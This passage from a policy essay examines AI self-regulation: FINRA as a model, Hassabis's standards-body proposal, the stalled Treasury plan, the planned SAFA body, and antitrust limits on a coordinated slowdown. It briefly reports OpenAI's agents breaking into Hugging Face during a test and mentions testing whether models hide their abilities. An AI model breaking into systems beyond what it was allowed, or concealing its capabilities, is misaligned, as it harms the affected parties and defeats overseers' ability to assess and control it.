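A developer can leave the Frontier Model Forum and keep operating, whereas federal law requires American stockbrokers to belong to the brokers' self-regulatory organization if they do business with the public. In 2026 the US Treasury and the head of Google DeepMind both promoted a similar system for AI, in which the industry would play a large part in regulating itself under government supervision.

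Wolfgang Streeck and Philippe Schmitter described the bargain behind such bodies in a 1985 essay, *Community, Market, State – and Associations?* The state gives an association a public status it couldn't acquire by itself, for example by making membership compulsory, giving its rules legal force, or agreeing to deal with nobody else in the industry. In return, the association makes its members do things that officials want but would struggle to enforce, since the members know their trade better than officials do.

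The association then has to satisfy both its members and the government, pressures that Streeck and Schmitter call the logic of membership and the logic of influence. Suppose the Forum's staff proposed that every member let outsiders check for biological-weapons risks before each release. If they weakened the rule until all six companies accepted it, officials would have little reason to rely on it. If they insisted on a strict version, a member could leave, and the association would no longer represent the industry in its dealings with officials.

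Compulsory membership eases this problem, because an association can then be strict without losing members. But it also takes away a company's simplest defence against an unfair rule, which is to leave. The state therefore has to offer other protections, such as approving the rules and hearing appeals.

### How American brokers regulate each other

William Gruver, a retired Goldman Sachs partner, recommends this model for AI in *FDR's lesson for AI regulation* (2026) and traces it to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Two senators had urged President Roosevelt to more or less nationalise the banks. Roosevelt refused, and he and Congress chose self-regulation for the securities markets under a new public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) was formed in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers absorbed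 the part of the New York Stock Exchange that policed its member firms.

FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms and over 600,000 individual brokers. Its members pay for it through fees, and its annual budget exceeds $1 billion, more than 300 times the Forum's revenue. A firm can't threaten to withhold its fees, because it would lose its right to trade if it did.

FINRA writes its own rules, but the SEC has to approve them, as law professor Andrew Tuch stressed in a report by the news site Le360. The SEC normally publishes a proposed rule for comment first, and it can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative, so a brokerage can't weaken a rule just by persuading other members.

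FINRA's examiners visit the riskiest firms every year and the others at least once every four years. They can demand documents and testimony, and a broker who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry. No evaluator inside Anthropic or OpenAI has comparable powers.

When FINRA's staff find a violation, they can bring a case before a hearing panel, which usually includes people from the industry. The panel can fine, suspend or expel a firm, or bar an individual from working for any member firm. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

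A self-regulator's fines can be large. In June 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, about 6% of its 2020 revenue, for misleading customers and other failures, and ordered it to pay about $12.6 million in restitution. At Anthropic's revenue pace in the third quarter of 2026, 6% of a year's revenue would be about $4 billion, twice the maximum fine that the EU's AI Act sets for makers of general-purpose models.

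However, a private body can't impose its harshest penalties entirely on its own authority. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. An expulsion ends a firm's business at once, and the judges thought letting a private organisation impose one without review was probably unconstitutional. A private AI regulator that could block a model's release might face the same objection, since a delay of a few weeks can decide who leads the market. Congress might have to give a public official the final decision on blocking a release, and that official would need to decide quickly.

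### What FINRA misses

FINRA's system catches a lot of misconduct but leaves many offenders at work. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied a decade of American brokers' disciplinary records in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019) and found that 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of these found another in the industry within a year, even though their new employers could have checked their public records.

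Compulsory membership doesn't help with business that falls outside the regulator's jurisdiction. Bernard Madoff's brokerage belonged to FINRA, which examined it regularly, but he ran his fraud through an investment advisory business that FINRA had no authority over. The SEC had jurisdiction but also missed the fraud. An AI regulator that could examine only models prepared for release would have a similar gap for models that a company uses internally.

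An instructive failure came in the 1990s, when the National Association of Securities Dealers both ran and policed the Nasdaq market. In 1994, two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers in many leading stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at customers' expense. The SEC investigated and in 1996 censured the association for failing to enforce its own rules against dealers who had strong influence over how it was run. The association agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years and to give people from outside the industry more power in governing it.

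The association protected its most powerful members even though membership was compulsory and the SEC had approved its rules. Outsiders found the problem by studying published prices, and the SEC had the power to act on their findings. AI safety has few records as public as share prices, so a supervisor would have to rely more on its own access to the companies.

FINRA now requires public governors to outnumber industry representatives on its board. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reports that critics still worry about "composition drift", in which the public members gradually acquire interests of their own that shift the board's attention away from the public. A retired executive who still owns shares in the industry could count as a public member despite those ties to the industry.

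### Why an association inspects more when an agency can step in

Peter DeMarzo, Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty (2005) explain in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* why an association of honest firms might still choose weak enforcement. In their model, customers hire agents who can cheat them, for example by reporting a smaller profit than they made. An association acting for the agents decides how often to investigate and how heavily to punish. The agents then compete for customers.

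In a simplified version, an agent can gain 10 by cheating, and the largest possible fine is 20. If the association investigates half of all cases, the expected fine is 10 and the agent has no reason to cheat. If it investigates only 40%, the expected fine falls to 8. The customer can still keep the agent honest by offering extra pay of 5, which the agent forfeits if caught. The agent then stands to lose 25, and 40% of that is 10.

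Competition can't eliminate that extra pay as it normally would, because customers would know that an agent who offered to work for less had a reason to cheat. By investigating less, the association therefore raises every member's income without anyone agreeing on prices. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that control over enforcement gives otherwise competitive firms considerable market power.

They then add a government that can also investigate, at a cost. Suppose the government would gain from starting its own investigations whenever the association investigated fewer than 45% of cases. The association would rather keep control, so it investigates 45%, and the extra pay drops to about 2.2. The government investigates nobody, but its threat removes more than half of what the members gained from weak enforcement. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the late 1930s, described this role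 as keeping a shotgun "behind the door", loaded and well oiled, in the hope of never using it.

| Who can investigate | Share of cases investigated | Extra pay needed to keep an agent honest |
|---|---|---|
| The association alone, with strict enforcement | 50% | 0 |
| The association alone, with weaker enforcement | 40% | 5 |
| The association, with a government ready to step in below 45% | 45% | 2.2 |

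The association does only enough to keep the government out. If investigating is so expensive that the government would step in only when coverage fell below 30%, an association covering 40% can ignore the threat. A government that wants a strict self-regulator therefore needs an agency that could do the work itself at a reasonable cost, even if it rarely does.

The model needs some adjustment for AI, because a dangerous AI system mostly harms people who are not the developer's customers. An AI association would gain from weak enforcement mainly by saving its members money and time, rather than by raising their pay. It would still have a reason to do just enough to keep the government from stepping in, but the American government's ability to do so is doubtful. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported concern in the industry that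 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, lacks the expertise and money to examine the most complex systems properly. Giving the center more testers might do more for self-regulation than writing another set of principles.

### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for an American-led standards body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA. Developers would submit their models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous hacking, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of deploying a model in the United States once the process had proved effective.

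Hassabis wanted a board of independent technical experts under federal oversight, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Le360 reported that the board would also include people from the open-model community. Government agencies and national laboratories would help develop the tests. The body could also start a coordinated slowdown if understanding of the risks fell behind the technology.

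Industry would provide most of the money because Hassabis thought a regulator would need a lot of it to attract world-class staff and pay for large-scale testing, CNA reported. This is a strong practical argument. A 0.2% levy on Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace would raise about $134 million a year, more than 40 times the Forum's total income.

The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry funding with the fees that credit-rating agencies took from the companies whose bonds they rated, an arrangement that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison fits the Accord better than it fits a single regulator funded by a fixed levy. An issuer that disliked one agency's opinion could hire another, whereas a developer that had to pay the levy could not switch regulators. Under the Accord, each signatory chooses and pays its own auditor.

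For the biological-weapons promise, Hassabis's plan would be considerably better than anything the developers have now. The same testers would give every company in the scheme the same test before release, and a company that skipped it would eventually lose access to the American market. Thirty days should be enough to run an established set of virology questions, but it is probably too short to study thoroughly whether a model hides its abilities, since METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how fast the company's research was accelerating.

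The move from voluntary to compulsory is the weakest part. The companies that join during the voluntary stage will tend to be the careful ones, so the process may look successful because it has never had to deal with a difficult member. It is also unclear who would decide that the process had worked well enough to become compulsory. If Congress decides, a company that opposes the compulsory stage could spend the voluntary stage lobbying against it.

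The Council on Foreign Relations also warns that a body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, a danger that brokers' regulators never faced. Some of its findings would be sensitive too, since a report on how a model helps with biological weapons could also help somebody build them. If intelligence agencies took charge of the work to protect these secrets, the public would learn little from it, but some of the worst dangers might go unexamined unless people with security clearances took part.

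The Council proposal would split the funding to limit the industry's influence. Neutral sources would pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, and developers would pay only for shared testing equipment. This would stop a company from buying influence over the standard, although it could still gain some by lending its engineers, who know the most about how to write one. FINRA has less protection against industry influence because the same industry fees fund both its rules and its examinations.

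### The Treasury's plan and how it stalled

Three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The plan under review would create an independent AI regulator reporting to the SEC.

The administration had been intervening case by case. In June it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI significantly changed a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the interventions excessive. A standing regulator with published tests would have given them more certainty, which is part of what an industry gains from the bargain Streeck and Schmitter describe.

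Bessent was also worried about the banks, which feared AI-led attacks on their systems. His plan would have let financial firms set the safety standards alongside the AI companies. Including them makes sense because banks would suffer from a breach and don't compete with the developers, but the plan included nobody with the same stake in preventing an epidemic.

Bloomberg did not report which tests the regulator would require, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do. The SEC has supervised self-regulators for decades, but its expertise is in protecting investors. It could check whether an AI regulator followed its own procedures, but it could not easily judge whether a test for biological risks was any good, or run a better one itself. The SEC would therefore be a weak threat, in DeMarzo and colleagues' terms, unless it could call on government testers.

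By late August the plan had become a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organization for companies with state-of-the-art models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*, also reported that progress had stopped. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk had held up one such plan by objecting directly to the president, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*.

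Musk had praised Hassabis's recommendations in July, so he may have objected to the details rather than the idea. But the companies of all three men signed the Accord at the end of September. It calls for some of the same things, including outside assessment, without a regulator to require them. This suggests that they were willing to make promises about safety but didn't want a new body with power over them, at least not one based so heavily on a competitor's ideas.

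An executive order would have been a weak basis for the regulator. A president can create a body by order and direct agencies to work with it, but generally can't make private companies join it, pay for it or accept its fines without authority from Congress. The next president could also revoke the order. FINRA has survived changes of administration because its powers rest on a statute.

In October Bessent called on the industry to police itself. "It is the people at the labs who have to accept responsibility," he said in an interview quoted in The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*. That task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is to report on what responsibility the federal government should have for AI, so it could still revive the plan in early 2027.

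### The developers' plan for a body of their own

Meanwhile, the White House had told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it became more involved. In mid-September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on a self-regulatory body based on Hassabis's idea. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

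Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tentatively call their planned body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. By early December no launch or chief executive had been made public, so almost everything known about it comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that its enforcement powers remain unspecified.

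The most detailed public summary of the plan is in Chinese, by a reporter for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. It lists four tasks for SAFA:

- supporting tests by third parties before a model is deployed;
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- working out what the companies' existing voluntary promises require in practice;
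- certifying auditors and the organisations they work for.

The third task would fill a gap, because the 2023 promise of outside red-teaming didn't specify how much testing was enough. SAFA could define the minimum testing for biological risks precisely enough that two observers would agree on whether a company had met it. Common rules on incidents could have required OpenAI to explain, on a fixed timetable, what its agents were doing in June and July. But a company that broke either rule would face no known penalty.

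Certifying auditors would give SAFA some indirect power over developers. Even if it could not punish a developer, it could withdraw an auditor's certificate. That certificate would become valuable if customers, insurers or state governments accepted audits only from certified firms. Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028. An auditor that feared losing a valuable certificate might refuse to approve poor work by a client that paid well.

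The same power would be dangerous if the developers held it. An evaluator that criticised one of the founders might worry about losing its certificate and, as a result, all its other clients. This would be worse than letting each company choose its own auditor, because an evaluator that upsets one client today can still work for a rival. A public agency, or at least a board on which the developers had no votes, would be a safer certifier.

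The founders have considered some well-qualified people. They approached Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, as possible chief executives, ETV Bharat reported. Their list for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They had not contacted everyone on their lists. Barnes and Christiano both know a great deal about testing, but either would have a conflict of interest. Barnes would be advising a body from which METR would presumably need a certificate, and Christiano would be advising one that sets standards for OpenAI.

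The founders haven't settled who else can join. They don't expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or most developers of open models, though the standards might cover those companies later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would set that threshold. Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and wants each company to answer for its own products, so he probably wouldn't accept a threshold set by three of his competitors. Smaller developers object too, and the head of the Canadian company Cohere has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel".

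SAFA's relationship to the Accord is also unclear. All three founders signed the Accord, whose signatories are due to hire auditors by 31 December. If SAFA starts in early 2027, those auditors will be at work before SAFA can certify any of them. The founders could bring the Accord's standards into SAFA, but Meta, Nvidia and xAI would then have to accept a body they had no part in designing.

One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that a new organisation would solve the problem, since companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating one. The warning is fair, given that three of the Forum's founders are now planning a second body to do some of what the first was meant to do. The more hopeful view is that they have recognised the Forum was too weak. If so, they could show it by giving SAFA's board a majority of outsiders and letting it name companies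 that break rules.

### Private regulators with a public licence

A government could instead license several private regulators and let developers choose between them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and certification would protect developers from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing their models.

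A developer would join if this protection were worth more than it cost to earn. If certification cost $50 million a year, a developer that expected to pay $80 million a year in claims over misuse would save $30 million by joining, while one that expected to pay only $20 million would stay out. The scheme would therefore attract the companies that expected the largest claims. That would be useful if the private regulators were strict, because those companies may also be the most dangerous, but if the regulators were lenient, the result would be adverse selection again.

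If somebody used a certified model to make a biological weapon, this protection would take away one of the victims' ways to get compensation from its developer. They could still bring some claims over other failures. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, no customer had misused anything, so protection of this kind shouldn't have covered the company.

Ball wants several regulators because nobody yet knows which methods work, and competing regulators could experiment with different standards, costs and ways of checking compliance. But they might also compete for developers by being lenient, as the rating agencies arguably did for issuers. Ball includes safeguards against this, but they would depend on a public authority that noticed when a regulator had become too friendly to developers and was willing to withdraw its licence, even if the country's largest AI company had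 chosen that regulator.

Ball's plan is stronger than Hassabis's in one respect, because it would have regulators oversee the whole company. Ball argues that "the model" is a poor basis for regulation because developers update their models almost weekly. Oversight of the company could include its research practices and models for internal use, which a test before release would miss. A regulator of this kind could have asked OpenAI about the alert of 27 June.

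California lawmakers considered a version of this idea in SB 813. As introduced in 2025, the bill allowed the attorney general to designate private bodies to certify AI models, and gave developers of certified models a defence against certain claims for injury or property damage. The attorney general could revoke a body's designation, for example if it was no longer independent of the industry. AB 1405, from the same year, originally required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report auditors' misconduct to that agency.

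California's new process for validating AI auditors addresses part of the problem with SAFA, because a state agency has no commercial reason to favour a lenient auditor. But validation alone doesn't make a developer hire a validated auditor or act on its findings.

### Who would hold the power

The table compares the main designs, including the Forum as it stands.

| Design | Who must join | Who approves the rules | Who can punish a member | Who can close the body down |
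|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Nobody | Its members | Nobody, under its published rules | Its members |
| FINRA | Nearly all brokers who deal with the public | The SEC | FINRA, with appeals to the SEC and the courts | The SEC, by revoking its registration, or Congress |
| Hassabis's proposal | Nobody at first, later any frontier developer deploying in the US | The body's board, under federal oversight | Unclear at first, later whoever controls access to the US market | Not specified |
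| Treasury-backed plan | Not settled | Not settled, though the body would report to the SEC | Not settled | Not settled |
| SAFA, as planned | Nobody | Probably the founding companies | Nobody, as far as is known | Probably the founding companies |
| Ball's framework | Nobody | Private regulators under government oversight | The private regulator, by withdrawing its certificate | The government, by withdrawing its authorisation |
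| SB 813, as introduced | Nobody | A private body, under a plan that the attorney general accepts | The private body, by withdrawing its certificate | The attorney general |

In two of these designs, the Forum and SAFA, the supervised companies could probably shut down their supervisor. Even if they never do, a director who knows that three companies can end the organisation will hesitate to publish a finding that embarrasses all three.

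The history of brokers' self-regulation gives some support to starting with voluntary membership. The National Association of Securities Dealers grew out of a voluntary conference of investment bankers, which registered with the SEC after Congress passed a law for such associations in 1938. The law didn't require firms to join, but it let the association forbid members to give outsiders the trade discounts they gave each other, and most firms found it hard to make a living without those discounts. Congress didn't make membership compulsory until 1983.

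A government not yet ready to require membership could give an AI body a similar advantage, perhaps by buying frontier models only from members in good standing. Plenty of people already use AI models from developers who have promised nothing, but Gruver expects that, even without government prompting, nobody would use an AI product from outside a self-regulatory organization, just as no investor would use a broker from outside FINRA. Investors, however, have little choice, because the law keeps such brokers out of the market. The 1938 law had to expressly permit the brokers' discount rule, because an agreement among competitors to refuse outsiders normal terms could otherwise have broken competition law.

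## What competition law lets rival developers agree on

An association that disciplines its members gets rivals to promise to hold products back and punishes those that break the promise. Both practices raise suspicion under competition law. If six developers promise to have outsiders check each model for biological-weapons risks before release, their customers may wait longer for new models than if each company had decided alone. A customer who objected could sue all six, including those that had kept the promise.

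The main American rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade a little, so courts apply the rule only to unreasonable restraints. They condemn some agreements per se, such as those to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers, which means companies can't defend them by showing that they did some good. Courts judge most other agreements case by case, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harmed competition, the companies can answer that it also helped competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefits.

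When competitors agree to produce less, courts ordinarily condemn the agreement without weighing its effects, because a shortage raises prices much as price-fixing does. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause in AI development the same way, since it takes the form of an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. He cites a 1984 case in which the Supreme Court struck down limits on televised college football. The Court did weigh the effects of those limits first, because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some things. AI developers couldn't easily use that argument, since each of them can build and sell a model without its rivals' help.

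A private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case recovers three times the harm, which can be enough to break up a coalition. In the earlier example, complying cost each company 3 and the law would have cost it 5. Suppose each company also thinks it has a 10% chance of losing an antitrust case over harm of 10. The trebled damages would be 30, which adds 3 to the expected cost of complying. Complying then costs 6, more than the 5 the law would cost, so the companies would prefer the law. Felstead adds that the prospect of years in court can deter companies even if they might eventually win.

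### When the reason is safety

In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that engineers who competed on price would do worse work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had chosen competition, so the engineers couldn't defend their rule by arguing that competition was bad for their trade. In 1990 the Court ruled that lawyers in Washington, D.C., had broken antitrust law by jointly refusing to take new cases for poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The lawyers had argued that better pay would mean a better defence for the poor, but the Court didn't accept this as a justification.

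Developers therefore have a better case if they can present safety as helping customers choose. A common test, for example, lets hospitals compare models and may lead more of them to buy one, and courts recognise that sort of benefit. But a check for biological-weapons risks mainly protects people who will never buy the model, so the best public reason for requiring it may count for little in court.

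Felstead thinks there may be merit in treating frontier AI differently. Because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on outsiders, a court might be more lenient toward a pause that is monitored and that only a failed test can trigger. One of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) objected to weighing such harms against competition, arguing that agencies aren't equipped to do it and that people would demand the same treatment for other social causes. The objection has some force, because if judges accept AI safety as a reason for rivals to produce less, an oil cartel could argue that it is fighting climate change.

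### The carmakers' agreement on pollution controls

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over a 1955 agreement among the American carmakers to share patents on pollution controls royalty-free. The agreement appeared to serve the public, since a company that found a way to reduce the smog in Los Angeles would have to let the others use it. The department alleged that the defendants had used the agreement to avoid competing on pollution control, and had agreed that none of the companies would install a new device before the others.

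Some of the allegations concerned California. In 1964 the carmakers told the state that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. That June the state approved devices from four independent companies, which meant the law would require controls on the 1966 models. The carmakers then found they could have their own controls ready a year earlier.

They settled in the autumn of 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The consent decree barred them from conspiring to delay pollution controls and restricted their exchange of confidential research and their joint statements to regulators.

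A defender of AI pacing can fairly reply that the carmakers allegedly delayed the safety device, whereas the developers would be delaying the dangerous product. But a joint minimum standard could still hold back safety work, as the carmakers allegedly did. If six developers agreed on one modest test for biological risks, and agreed not to embarrass each other by doing more, none would have a commercial reason to develop a better test. The rule is safer, both legally and for the public, if it sets a minimum and leaves every company free to exceed it and to advertise doing so.

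### From shared warnings to a common pause

The table ranks six kinds of cooperation by legal risk. The ranking is rough, because a court would look at the details of each agreement and at how much of the market its members control.

| What the rivals agree to do | Legal risk | What makes it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Share information about threats | Low | Adding prices, launch dates or business plans |
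| Run common tests | Fairly low | Showing rivals the results for unreleased models |
| Write joint standards | Moderate | Letting some companies vote to shut out others' products |
| Expel a member | Moderate | Withholding something a company needs in order to compete |
| Refuse to supply a non-member | High | Joint control of chips, data centres or customers |
| Slow development together | Highest | Fixed limits that no safety finding triggers or lifts |

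Rival developers can warn each other about a new jailbreak without revealing prices or plans. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement also covers dangerous capabilities, which are a little riskier to discuss because a company that describes what its unreleased model can do may reveal what it is about to sell. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason. An outside tester could reduce the risk of revealing product plans by giving each company's results only to that company and the government.

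Joint standards are common and usually lawful, but companies have also used safety standards against competitors. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association was about to approve plastic conduit for electrical wiring. Steel conduit makers, threatened by the change, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic at its annual meeting, where the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. A jury awarded a plastic conduit maker $3.8 million, which antitrust law trebles, and the Supreme Court upheld the result in 1988. AI developers that sell access to closed models could do something similar by writing a standard that no open-weight model can meet. They might have good safety reasons for it, but a court would examine who had voted and on what evidence.

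Competition law gives industry groups some room to expel members. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops had expelled one of them without a hearing. The Supreme Court declined to treat the expulsion as automatically illegal, because the shop hadn't shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something essential to competing. The Frontier Model Forum could probably expel a company that skipped its safety tests, since a developer can sell models without being a member. That might change if membership became the only way to get insurance or government contracts.

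Organised refusals to deal are much riskier. In the 1930s, dress designers formed a guild to stop other manufacturers copying their designs. Its members agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies, and the guild held hearings and fined members that broke its rules. The Supreme Court ruled against the guild in 1941 and would not consider whether copying was wrong, because the guild had in effect set up a private government with its own court. An AI self-regulator with investigators, hearings and the power to cut companies off would look much the same, unless a statute authorised it.

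The New York Stock Exchange regulated its members under a federal statute but still lost a similar case in 1963. It had told them to disconnect their private wires to a Texas broker who wasn't a member, without giving him reasons or a hearing. The Supreme Court accepted that securities law might have justified the decision if the exchange had treated him fairly. This suggests that a publicly supervised AI industry association should give a company notice, reasons and a chance to reply before penalising it. A cloud provider can generally drop a reckless developer legally under its own policy, but three competing providers that agree to do so would need a much better defence.

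A promise to slow down together carries the most legal risk, but how much also depends on its design. Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the others stop work on similar models until the problem has a fix. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement to challenge, but no company can be sure its rivals will stop. If they all sign a contract to pause, a court may condemn it outright. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses, would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still halt another's work.

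Commitment, notice to rivals, verification and penalties make a pause hold, but Felstead points out that a plaintiff would use these same features to prove that the companies had an agreement.

The biological-weapons promise falls between a joint standard and a pause. It is mostly a standard if it requires an outside test of fixed length and then lets each company decide for itself whether to sell its model. If the companies vote on whether a rival's model may go on sale, they are controlling that rival's output.

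### Amodei's proposal and the waiver he asked for

Amodei published his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September 2026. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, he argued for acting now because developers were using AI to build its successors faster than safety research could follow, and because the breach at Hugging Face had shown how weak the existing safeguards were. He wanted development to slow down, not stop. His first step was embedded evaluators. The second was for developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits, and the third was an international arrangement, with inspections, that would include undemocratic governments.

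Under the second step, companies could agree on checkpoints. For instance, if a model could break into software at a certain success rate, its developer would have to obtain specified certifications of its alignment before developing or deploying it further. Amodei also suggested limits on the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI.

A checkpoint has the best chance in court, because it resembles a safety standard and a company can pass it by doing better work. A cap on computing power is closer to a production quota, since it applies no matter how safe the model is. But the cap is probably easier to verify, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge a model's alignment.

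Amodei acknowledged the legal difficulty and wrote that the government could help to mediate talks between developers, or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). A waiver for conversations wouldn't necessarily cover any resulting agreement. Koenig reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would let them carry out a coordinated slowdown (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, 2026). Altman said on the day the essay came out that OpenAI didn't think it had to wait for an exemption before starting work.

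Encouragement from officials doesn't protect companies from competition law as a formal waiver would. In the 1930s a group of oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support its price, and later argued that the government had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that officials who had "winked at" the scheme couldn't give it immunity, because Congress had set a formal process for approval and the companies hadn't used it. So neither Trump's presence at the signing of the Accord nor a White House suggestion that developers write standards together would protect them if those standards limited output.

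### How officials answered

Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission's chair, responded to the essay three days later. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, according to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' analyses. He worried that large developers would get both costly rules that keep small competitors out and permission to cooperate with one another. PYMNTS reported similar doubts among legislators and smaller technology companies in *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026) went further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the request a ruse.

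Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was more welcoming. He suggested that existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety, and said if anyone at a frontier developer wanted to discuss a concern, "they would get a meeting". Two former Biden administration officials also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, argued that existing laws deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division, said the law doesn't prohibit "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security" and that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products.

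Kanter is right about a company that only has to make its own product safe, but he doesn't address one that would lose by slowing down alone, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. None of the four officials endorsed an agreement to slow down together. Their assurances apply best to warnings and tests, where the companies faced the least legal risk.

Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination because they feared a slippery slope without one.

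Companies have had little official guidance since December 2024, when the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. The agencies have since opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines, and in September the Justice Department was reported to be considering guidance on AI safety, but neither had appeared by early December 2026. The department issued AI guidance on 3 December, but it covers how prosecutors should assess companies' compliance programmes, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026).

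### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four paying subscribers to Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT or Grok sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) in a federal court in Northern California. They want to represent all such subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, which made the subscriptions less valuable. As evidence, they cite public replies from 12 September in which Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported Amodei's proposals.

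The plaintiffs also trace the coordination back to July, when senior employees of several developers signed a statement about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws': Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google face lawsuit over ‘illegal agreement’*. They don't object to a company slowing its own work. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation. The Supreme Court has protected such joint lobbying since 1961, even by competitors who hope to gain from the result.

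The plaintiffs' main difficulty is proving an agreement. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts that plausibly suggest one, because rivals often behave alike without conspiring. Four executives who publicly say the industry should slow down haven't promised each other to do anything by any date. OpenAI also had its own reasons for its pauses, and the August pause came before the essay. Records of the regular meetings that the Accord's signatories have promised to hold might give a later plaintiff better evidence.

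Subscribers would also have to show what they lost, which is difficult when the model they missed out on was never built. But if 10 million subscribers each lost $60 over a year, the damages would be $600 million, or $1.8 billion after trebling. The plaintiffs could collect the full amount from any one defendant, so the smallest member of a pacing agreement could end up paying the largest member's share.

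The case still seems to be at an early stage. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) listed it as a new lawsuit on 8 November, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

### What each remedy would cover

| Remedy | What it covers | What it leaves out | Who could still sue |
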